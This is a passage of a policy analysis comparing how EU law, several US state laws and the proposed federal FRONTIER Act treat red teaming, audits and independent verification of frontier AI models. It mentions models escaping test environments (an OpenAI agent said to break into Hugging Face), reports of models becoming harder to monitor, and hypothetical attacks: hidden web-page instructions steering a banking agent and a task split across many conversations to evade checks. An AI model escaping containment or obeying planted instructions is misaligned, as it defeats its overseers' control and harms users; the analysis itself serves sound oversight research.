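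Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. This is unclear because the models escaped during testing, while much EU product law applies only once a company puts a product on the market. The code is clearer, since signatories agree to assess and reduce risks throughout development. But the code is voluntary, so it can't extend the Act to cover something legislators left out.

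*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

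### Do companies set their own standard?

Critics can object that a few companies decide what counts as good testing and are then judged by it. The definition of "best practice" supports this objection, because it depends on what developers accept. Developers also choose their risk limits and their outside evaluators. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches the third draft's safety measures with excerpts from leading companies' public documents.

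The definition of "state of the art" partly answers the objection. If every developer cut its testing, best practice could get worse, but research that had shown a better method would remain at the forefront. Outside evaluators can add to that research. UK AISI, for example, found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI then had to fix. A developer that ignored the methods used to find them would find it hard to claim that its own tests were state of the art.

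However, outsiders still depend on developers for early access to models, and few could afford automated attacks on the scale of OpenAI's. Outsiders may also struggle to identify the state of the art. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, says that METR does not believe the example is state of the art.

That leaves the AI Office to decide, subject to the EU's courts, and it has started with the evaluators. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, and in October it published a report on the experts' comments, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A good scoring system would make it harder for a developer to choose a weak or friendly evaluator.

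Judging the tests themselves requires more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power. Without that ability, the AI Office could ask a developer why it considered its red teaming state of the art, but would struggle to disprove the answer.

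## State laws in California, New York, Illinois, Texas and Colorado

California and New York let frontier developers choose their own tests but require them to publish their choices. Illinois also requires an outside audit. Texas offers a legal defence to companies that follow a recognised framework, and Colorado's 2024 AI act combined such a defence with a duty. All five laws refer to outside standards or industry practice, but small differences in wording determine whether a developer must follow them or only describe its approach to them. Congress is considering bills that would override some of these laws.

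### Publishing an approach to standards

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train frontier models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone release a biological weapon.

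The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" and using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, has almost the same list, but *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject.

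A developer can comply with both the California and New York laws without following any outside standard. In California, it could presumably write that it has reviewed the published standards, found none that suits its models, and relies on its own methods. In New York, it would have to explain that decision more fully, perhaps by naming the standards it rejected. Neither law requires any particular red teaming.

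Once the framework is public, the developer must keep to it. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each failure. In New York the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). A developer that promised four weeks of outside red teaming and allowed only two could therefore face a fine, while a competitor that promised "appropriate testing" and allowed two days probably would not. This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. A developer can also weaken its promises if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

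When releasing a new model, the developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It may report that no outsiders took part, if that is true. Under California's law, developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices in these disclosures.

California and New York both turned one industry practice, publishing a framework, into a minimum standard. The findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which closely follow California's, describe this as "an industry best practice" that major developers had adopted voluntarily, but add that some developers gave too little information. The laws require the more secretive companies to do roughly what the more open ones already did. Legislators could do this because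 companies had converged on a recognisable practice, which they haven't done for red teaming.

The two states differ more in how they can update their laws. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and companies covered, but only the legislature can make the changes. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, ARI argues that the law "lacks updateability" and that a federal law should let agencies turn industry's best practices into mandatory standards.

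New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may also consider further reporting and publication requirements (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). It could, for example, make developers publish how long their red teams worked. It would be harder for the office to use this power to set a minimum length for the testing itself, since the statute doesn't require developers to test for a set time.

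ARI had considered New York's original bill a better model because it required reasonable safety protocols and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The governor signed that bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final version also omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts.

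Other states have considered stronger wording. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey of state laws and bills, reports that some frontier-model bills would require a developer's framework to incorporate, or at least consider, national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. Two Illinois bills, SB 3312 and HB 4799, would also require officials to consider the same standards when writing rules under the law. If the framework had to incorporate them, a developer that followed none would be in breach. But the bills don't name any standards, so a court would first have to decide which ones count.

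### California's vetoed alternative

A year before SB 53, California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some models adapted from them. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have had to "take reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The developer could not have released a model while such a risk remained, and would have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

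SB 1047 would have required developers to consider "industry best practices" and guidance from bodies such as NIST. A developer could have complied without following any outside standard, but it would have needed to show that it had considered such standards and that its own methods amounted to reasonable care. A court would have compared its safety protocol with those of companies that made similarly powerful models. The bill made that comparison "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not have won just by matching its competitors. The maximum fine for a first violation that caused harm would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or more than $10 million for a covered model trained from scratch.

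To keep up with changing practice, SB 1047 would also have required a state agency, each year from 2027, to revise the computing thresholds, issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks and write "binding auditing requirements" for the annual audits that developers would have had to commission. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the rules and guidance. One seat was for someone from the AI industry and another for an expert in AI safety, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. This restriction would have excluded most people who run red teams at frontier developers, whereas company employees can sit on the European standards committee.

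The agency's audit rules had to be consistent, at a minimum, with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and NIST. The institute's draft on misuse risk would have given the agency little to base those rules on, but the bill allowed California to be stricter than the guidance.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict rules even to basic uses of a large model. He wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

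That last objection is hard to reconcile with SB 1047's annual rules. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and has a weaker way of staying up to date. His concern about thresholds makes more sense given the consequences of a mistake. A company covered unnecessarily by a disclosure law has to publish some documents, while under SB 1047 it would have faced audits, possible limits on release and much larger fines.

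### Auditing without settled standards

Illinois requires the independent audit that California and New York left out. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, making Illinois the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law copies most of SB 53's disclosure duties, including its wording on standards and best practices, so in Illinois too a developer that follows no outside standard must publish its approach, and it must then let an auditor check whether it did what it published.

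Audits under Illinois SB 315 begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Scott Wisor, policy director at the Secure AI Project, complained that until now "the AI companies grade their own homework", according to anintent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits*.

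Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. Unlike DORA's rules for banks' testers, the Act sets no minimum years of experience.

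Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require them to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The law doesn't expressly give them access to the model, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a red-teaming exercise would have to argue that access was necessary to check compliance. The final report must cover, among other things, whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations, the company's internal controls and the audit's methods. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

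SB 315 requires an auditor to work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't define these words. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines the phrase that way, referring to the standards that the accountants' Auditing Standards Board sets "from time to time". If a court read SB 315 in the same sense, the law would contain a dynamic reference to a private body's rules, although those rules were written for financial audits.

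Accountants' standards could still help with part of the work, because they cover matters such as independence, planning, evidence and record-keeping, all of which an auditor needs when checking a red-teaming report. But financial auditors also rely on accounting principles, which determine, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue. Without those principles, an auditor could confirm that a company had added up its figures correctly but not that the figures meant anything. AI safety has no generally accepted equivalent. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and AEF-1 sets conditions for outside evaluations, but neither determines how many jailbreaks a developer may leave unfixed.

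One developer's framework might promise that two outside teams will each spend 20 working days attacking the safeguards against biological misuse, and that the chief executive will read their reports before release. An auditor can check the contracts, the testers' time records and the date the chief executive received the reports, and can report a deviation if one team had only 12 days. Another developer might promise "rigorous adversarial testing in line with best practices" and hold a single afternoon session. The auditor may suspect that this falls short, but has no agreed definition of "rigorous" to prove it.

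The Illinois audit works best on developers that make specific promises, but the penalty for breaking them gives developers a reason to stay vague. SB 1047 addressed this problem by requiring each safety protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Illinois adopted the audit without that clause or the provision in SB 1047 that let an agency write binding rules for auditors.

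Auditors may fill part of the gap. Because each published report must describe the audit's methods, subject to redactions, firms can compare their work with others', and the practices they share may become the "best practices" that the law mentions. However, only a few companies will buy these audits, and they may prefer undemanding auditors. From 2029, a state agency must report each year on developments in frontier-model safety and any changes it recommends to the law. It could recommend testing criteria, but these would take effect only if legislators adopted them.

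### Standards as a defence in Texas and Colorado

Texas's AI law, in force since 1 January 2026 (Texas Legislature, 2025), bans certain harmful uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage self-harm. It doesn't require companies to follow a standard, but a company accused of a violation can cite in its defense that it followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI risks, or another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework.

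Lawyers summarise this defence in different ways. According to *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*, a company escapes liability if it discovers a violation through feedback from others, testing that includes "adversarial or red-team testing", state agencies' guidelines, or compliance with the "most recent version" of NIST's profile for generative AI or a comparable framework. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* instead treats substantial compliance with a framework as a defence, whether or not it led the company to discover the violation. Only the second reading would protect a company that followed the framework but never noticed its violation. The first seems closer to the statute, because Fryc's citation places the framework in the same numbered paragraph as the other three routes, as a fourth sub-item.

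On either reading, a company gains from red teaming. Without the defence, its lawyers might worry that a written test result would later be used to prove that the company had broken the law. Under the Texas defence, finding the violation through a test can protect the company. Texas does not require companies to follow an outside standard, and a company that follows none can still use the defence if its own red team finds the problem.

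The words "most recent version" make this a dynamic reference, so a new edition of NIST's profile would change the defence without a vote by the Texas legislature. That is easier to accept than a dynamic reference that sets a legal duty, because NIST is a public agency and nobody has to follow its profile. The alternative, following any recognised framework, is looser because a company could choose the least demanding one. The company also would not know whether a court considered that framework "recognized" until after it was sued.

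Colorado's 2024 act required deployers, the businesses that use high-risk AI systems, to have a "risk management policy and program" aligned with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. According to Fryc, it was the first act in the country to impose such a duty. If the attorney general sued, both deployers and developers could also use compliance with such a framework as an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. The 2024 text gave this defence only to companies that had also found and corrected the violation, for example through red teaming. A company that followed no outside framework would have lost the defence, and a deployer would also have broken its duty.

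In 2026 Colorado's AI Policy Working Group proposed a revision that, according to Fryc, would remove the act's references to outside standards. Because the duty and the defence relied on the same frameworks, the proposal would end both the requirement for deployers to align their programmes with NIST's framework and the statutory protection they earned by doing so. A company could still present its compliance with the framework to a court as evidence that it had been careful.

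### Bills that would reward best practices

Some proposed laws would extend Texas's approach to lawsuits by people harmed by AI systems. Fryc lists bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would offer developers a safe harbour from product liability claims. To qualify, a developer must test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and file a data sheet with the state's attorney general. The sheet must include "results of red-teaming testing" and the steps the developer took, to the same standard, to reduce the risks it found.

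The last phrase in that requirement could describe the red teaming, the corrections or both. If it covers only the corrections, a developer could run a weak test, fix the one fault it found and file the result. The bills' general testing requirement might prevent this, but it uses the same undefined phrase. Legislators could make the safe harbour harder to abuse by requiring the data sheet to state who ran the tests, for how long and with what access.

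New York's S 1169 would require developers and deployers to follow a risk management policy that conforms with NIST's framework or with another standard that the attorney general designates. Fryc points out that most other bills leave open who decides which standards count. The attorney general could designate a red-teaming standard when a good one appeared, much as the FDA adds a standard to its list. New Yorkers elect their attorney general, so voters could hold that person responsible for the choice. But the office would need specialists to evaluate possible standards, and companies that disliked a stricter standard could still follow NIST's general framework.

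Under Washington's HB 2157, a company would be presumed to have complied with the bill's requirements if it followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Deployers would also get a rebuttable presumption if their risk management framework conformed to one of these or to a similarly rigorous standard.

### When a whole industry skips a cheap test

Industry practice already matters in court without any of these bills. In a negligence case, an injured person must show, among other things, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. To judge this, courts often look at what others in the same business do. Fryc quotes a South Carolina decision from 2000 that called evidence of industry standards and customs "often highly probative". A federal court in Florida accepted advisory guidelines as evidence but did not treat them as conclusive.

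The classic American decision on this point is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, the T.J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Crews on other tugs had heard storm warnings on the radio and taken shelter, but neither of these tugs had a working receiver. The tugs' owner could argue that the trade had no custom of supplying radios, since only one company on that coast supplied them.

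The federal appeals court in New York still found the tugs unseaworthy. Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Radio receivers were cheap and fairly reliable. Courts, not the trade, had the final say on which precautions the law required.

Suppose a university publishes a test that hides instructions in ordinary web pages and checks whether an AI agent obeys them. The test takes two days and costs $50,000, but a year later no frontier developer uses it. One of these developers releases an agent that handles customers' banking. A criminal hides instructions in a web page, and the agent sends him $20 million from several hundred accounts. When the customers sue, the developer proves that all its competitors also skip the test. Under the reasoning in *The T.J.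 Hooper*, the competitors' practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court could still find the developer negligent because the test was public, cheap and likely to catch the fault.

In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand suggested a formula for such decisions. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

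*B* < *P* × *L*

If the agent had a 1% chance of causing the $20 million loss, the expected loss was $200,000, four times the cost of the test, so the developer should have run it. If the chance was only 0.1%, the expected loss was $20,000, and skipping the test looks reasonable. AI developers have few records comparable to shipowners' long experience of storms, so the two sides' experts could easily disagree about the probability by a factor of ten.

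The customers would also have to prove that the test would have prevented their loss. This was fairly easy to believe about radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, because other tugs had taken shelter. For the agent, experts would need to show that the test would have exposed this weakness and that the developer would then have fixed it. The court decided *The T.J. Hooper* four years after the storm, and a developer could release many models in that time. Negligence law can therefore punish an industry that lags, but court decisions come too slowly to guide developers on what to test before the next release.

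State disclosure laws could help such plaintiffs. The California, New York and Illinois laws each preserve duties under other law, so a developer that has published everything required can still be liable for negligence. Its competitors' frameworks might show that one of them ran the test, which would undermine the claim that nobody does. Even a company that meets industry standards can have to pay punitive damages. Fryc cites cases in which manufacturers met those standards but resisted safer designs to save money, or knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people. A developer that had read the university's paper and decided to save the $50,000 might face a similar accusation.

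The proposed safe harbours could remove this possibility. A judge might decide that "best practices" means more than common practice, and that a leading university's test qualifies. But the bills refer to industry practices, and the developer could argue that the test doesn't count because no company runs it. If the judge agreed, the developer would be protected because its competitors had also neglected the test.

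## The FRONTIER Act and rival proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to decide whether their precautions against catastrophe are adequate. An auditor in Illinois, by contrast, can report whether a developer kept the promises in its safety framework, but can't reject promises that are too weak. The bill would also override much of the frontier-safety law of California, New York and Illinois.

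Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a June 2026 discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By early December Congress had not passed it.

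### Which developers the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
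| Large frontier | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework; commission a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Hire an IVO, which reports at least every six months |

A company has to exceed both amounts to enter a higher tier, so a research company that had spent $12 billion but sold almost nothing would need neither a framework nor an IVO, however capable its models were.

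The Commerce Department must review the thresholds every two years, but it may only raise them. In each review it must consider advances in algorithms, which let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Such advances are a reason to lower the 10^26 threshold, as the release of DeepSeek R1 suggested, but only Congress could do that.

A July 2026 proposal from Warner's office (2026) for an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board avoids this problem by defining frontier models by what they can do. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. That definition wouldn't become outdated as training got cheaper. But a developer can count operations before it starts training, whereas it might have to test a model to find out what it can do, and someone would have to settle disputes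 about the result.

### Two kinds of check

The yearly audit requirement closely follows the Illinois law, including its rules on choosing and paying the auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer kept to its own framework.

The drafters changed two details. Auditors would get access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. They would also follow "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", where Illinois refers to generally accepted auditing *standards*. The new wording is harder for a court to read as a reference to accountants' rules, but it gives an auditor even less to look up.

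An IVO judges whether a developer has its risks under control, while an auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. Suppose a framework promises that two outside teams will spend 20 days trying to get help with biological weapons from each new model, but doesn't cover agents that break into computer systems. If both teams did their 20 days, the auditor reports full compliance. The IVO has to ask whether a company with these models can leave out agents and still control its risks. It also has to assess models that the company uses only internally, which matters because the incidents of summer 2026 began inside developers' own tests.

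The IVO sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it. The report must recommend corrections and describe any limits on the IVO's access. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An unfavourable report doesn't stop a release. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, but the statute sets no deadline for finishing the work and no fine for leaving it undone. The Commerce Department's rules must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory, so officials could fill this gap.

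The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on this ground through any other process.

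### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under the bill's definition, which IVOs would apply, a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will help cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the developer's precautions pass the bill's test. Now suppose a better filter would cost $100 million and halve the chance of disaster. The filter would prevent $5 billion in expected losses, so under Judge Hand's formula for negligence the developer should install it. The bill apparently doesn't require the filter, because the benefits already outweigh the risk without it.

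The test therefore allows a more useful model to pose more danger, and the people who benefit from the model may not be the people it endangers. German nuclear law was stricter. It allowed authorities to license a plant only if damage was practically ruled out, and producing more electricity did not justify a greater risk.

The answer also depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure well. If the IVO puts the chance of disaster at 10%, the expected loss rises to $100 billion and the same precautions no longer pass. Red teaming can show that a skilled attacker needs six hours to get past a safeguard, but not how many such attackers will try or how many would then build a weapon, so two honest IVOs could run identical tests and reach opposite conclusions.

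Officials could reduce this variation by prescribing how IVOs must make such estimates, but they could not replace the test itself, because the statute sets it.

### Who would keep the requirements current

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days after enactment to set separate minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and IVOs' assessments, through ordinary rulemaking with public notice and comment. This deadline is a third shorter than the one NIST had for its red-teaming guidance, which it never finished.

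The under secretary must review the framework rules at least once a year, but the bill sets no review date for the assessment rules, which matter more for red teaming. The under secretary must write the assessment rules "taking into account relevant approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", but could consider a good red-teaming method, reject it, and still comply. The vetoed California bill similarly instructed companies, rather than an official, to "consider" best practices.

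The framework rules also have a weakness. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office explains that developers' frameworks must meet the under secretary's minimum requirements, but the section that tells developers to write frameworks doesn't expressly require this, and the fines are for violating that section. A court would probably read the section together with the minimum requirements, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a phrase.

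Most of the updating would happen through the IVOs. To get a licence, an organisation has to submit a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks and methods it will use
- how it will keep them up to date as models change
- how it will recommend corrections and check that developers make them
- the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors

The under secretary may grant the licence only if every element of the plan is adequate and the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular risks, such as biological weapons, can advise on the decision. The under secretary would choose these experts, whereas Congress reserved seats on the voting-machine committee for particular organisations.

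This arrangement would give the United States several testing standards at once, each written by a private organisation and approved by an official. It avoids the constitutional objection to dynamic references, since the government approves each plan. However, the public might never see the plans, because the bill requires developers to publish IVOs' reports but doesn't require anyone to publish the methods separately.

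The under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that new technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete. The under secretary must also revoke it if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had found the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. This exception gives an IVO a good reason to report faults it might otherwise play down.

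### A new attack under the bill

Suppose the law is in force and an IVO reports on 15 January 2030 that a very large developer has adequate safeguards. On 1 February, a university publishes a new red-teaming technique that divides a forbidden task among dozens of harmless-looking conversations and reassembles the answers. The IVO's approved methods examine one conversation at a time, so they miss it. Testers who use the technique can get a complete plan for an attack on a power grid.

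The technique is not a "critical safety incident" under the bill's definition, because nobody has stolen the model, lost control of it or suffered harm, so the developer does not have to report it within 72 hours. The IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that its January finding no longer holds, but the bill sets no deadline for it to try the technique.

If the IVO tries it in March and reaches its conclusion on 1 April, its report is due by 8 April. The developer must describe its planned corrections by 15 April, and the IVO must give an opinion on them by 22 April. The developer must send the description and the opinion to the under secretary by 29 April. If the IVO thinks the danger is imminent, it must refer the matter by 4 April to the Secretary of Commerce, who may issue an emergency order.

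| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Try the new technique | IVO | None |
| Report that the earlier finding no longer holds | IVO | 7 days after reaching that conclusion |
| Refer an imminent catastrophic risk | IVO | 72 hours after reaching that conclusion |
| Describe the corrections | Developer | 7 days after receiving the report |
| Give an opinion on the corrections | IVO | 7 days after receiving the description |
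| Send the response and opinion to the government | Developer | 21 days after receiving the report |
| Finish the corrections | Developer | None in the statute |
| Revoke the licence of an IVO with obsolete methods | Under secretary | None |
| Revise the rules for assessments | Under secretary | None |

All the deadlines fall in the middle of the process, after someone has recognised the problem. An IVO that never tried the technique could keep testing one conversation at a time, again find the safeguards adequate, and send its next regular report by 15 July.

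The under secretary could prevent this by ordering an extra assessment, which the bill allows at any time after a significant change in risk. The under secretary could also refuse a licence to any IVO whose plan doesn't promise to meet a deadline, such as trying every serious published attack within 20 working days. An IVO that broke that promise could lose its licence. Either way, the deadline would depend on an official's decision, and the next official could drop it.

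Other developers may have the same weakness. The bill doesn't require the under secretary to pass one IVO's discovery on to the others, and its publication rule covers the six-monthly reports but not the supplemental ones. A large developer below the top tier would have no IVO. Its auditor would compare the company's conduct with a framework written before the technique existed, and could truthfully report that the company had complied.

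### Is the flexibility worth the risk?

Supporters value the freedom the bill gives assessors. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, says the bill "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". Competing IVOs could improve their methods, and the government could remove IVOs whose work failed in practice. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, praised the "strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces with Trahan's announcement. A senior OpenAI executive also endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

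The comparison with OSHA's forklift rule supports the use of IVOs. An IVO could add a new attack to its tests the week the attack appeared, without a hearing or a vote in Congress. But an IVO would also be free to do nothing, so the design needs a regulator who can tell good testing methods from bad ones.

It isn't clear that the bill creates such a regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation, even though the under secretary would be one of the most important AI regulators in the world. Presidents nominate the department's other under secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. The June draft gave similar responsibilities to the director of CAISI, the government's existing testing centre. The July bill never mentions CAISI, so the new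 office might have to recruit its own experts. The bill also authorises no money for the office, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

Another weakness is that the developer picks its own IVO. Few companies have $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, so an IVO would have few potential clients. If it had three and lost one for being strict, it might lose a third of its income. The statute forbids fees that depend on the result for the yearly audit, but not for IVOs, whose conflicts of interest it leaves to the under secretary's rules.

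The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason to be strict, but that threat may be distant. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could work for years before anyone discovered that it had approved inadequate safeguards. People harmed by a model would also find it very hard to sue the IVO, because they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be liable at all. Immunity makes it easier for small specialist firms to enter the business, since one lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt them, but it also removes the fear of being sued that makes other professionals careful.

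Congress would get a yearly report from its auditors on whether IVOs were independent in practice. It could do more to protect their independence by having the under secretary assign an IVO to each developer, or by paying IVOs from a common fund, as some members have proposed for voting-machine laboratories. An assigned IVO could still be incompetent, but it would not have to please the developer to keep the work.

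*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without "truly independent verification" and records made at the time. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep reports and supporting materials for five years. It doesn't require developers to record each red-teaming attempt as it happens, so an IVO that arrived months later might see only the attempts the developer chose to write up.

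Employees could fill some of these gaps, since they know what a company tested and what it skipped. The June draft protected whistleblowers, but the July bill does not. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another post on LessWrong, notes that an employee could lose their job for using the bill's confidential reporting channel. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes the same criticism.

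### What would happen to state law

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. If a federal statute doesn't address pre-emption, state laws generally stay in force unless they conflict with it. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The first area expressly includes the methods and results of red teaming. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws it has in mind.

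The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version covers fewer subjects, a change Purser welcomed, but its preemption has no end date. Even if the federal requirements became outdated after ten years, a state couldn't set a higher minimum for red teaming.

States would keep the power to enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. These would normally include negligence law, so a court could still find a whole industry careless for skipping a cheap test. States could also regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors, and set conditions for the systems their own agencies buy. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and IVOs' findings, and could sue developers that broke the federal rules.

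Timing is a problem because the state duties would end before all the federal ones had begun. Suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027. California could immediately lose the power to make developers follow their published frameworks, but the federal duty to have a framework would not start until 1 January 2028. The rules for licensing IVOs would be due by 30 June 2027, but the bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence. If the first licence were granted on 1 October 2027, developers would have until 1 October 2028 to hire an IVO, and its first report might not arrive until April 2029.

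One reaction published with Trahan's announcement called for delaying pre-emption until the federal rules were ready. This would add little burden, since developers already have to comply with the state laws. The word "new" in the bill might also let a state argue that it could keep enforcing an earlier law, though the sponsors clearly intend otherwise. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that overriding state laws is risky if the federal replacement might not survive review.

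### Revising the bill

In August, after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and pressed for a committee vote in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The July text would probably have required OpenAI to report the escape as a loss of control, but its list of subjects that developers' frameworks must cover doesn't include keeping a model contained during tests. The under secretary could add the subject by rule, while an amendment would guarantee that every large developer had to cover it.

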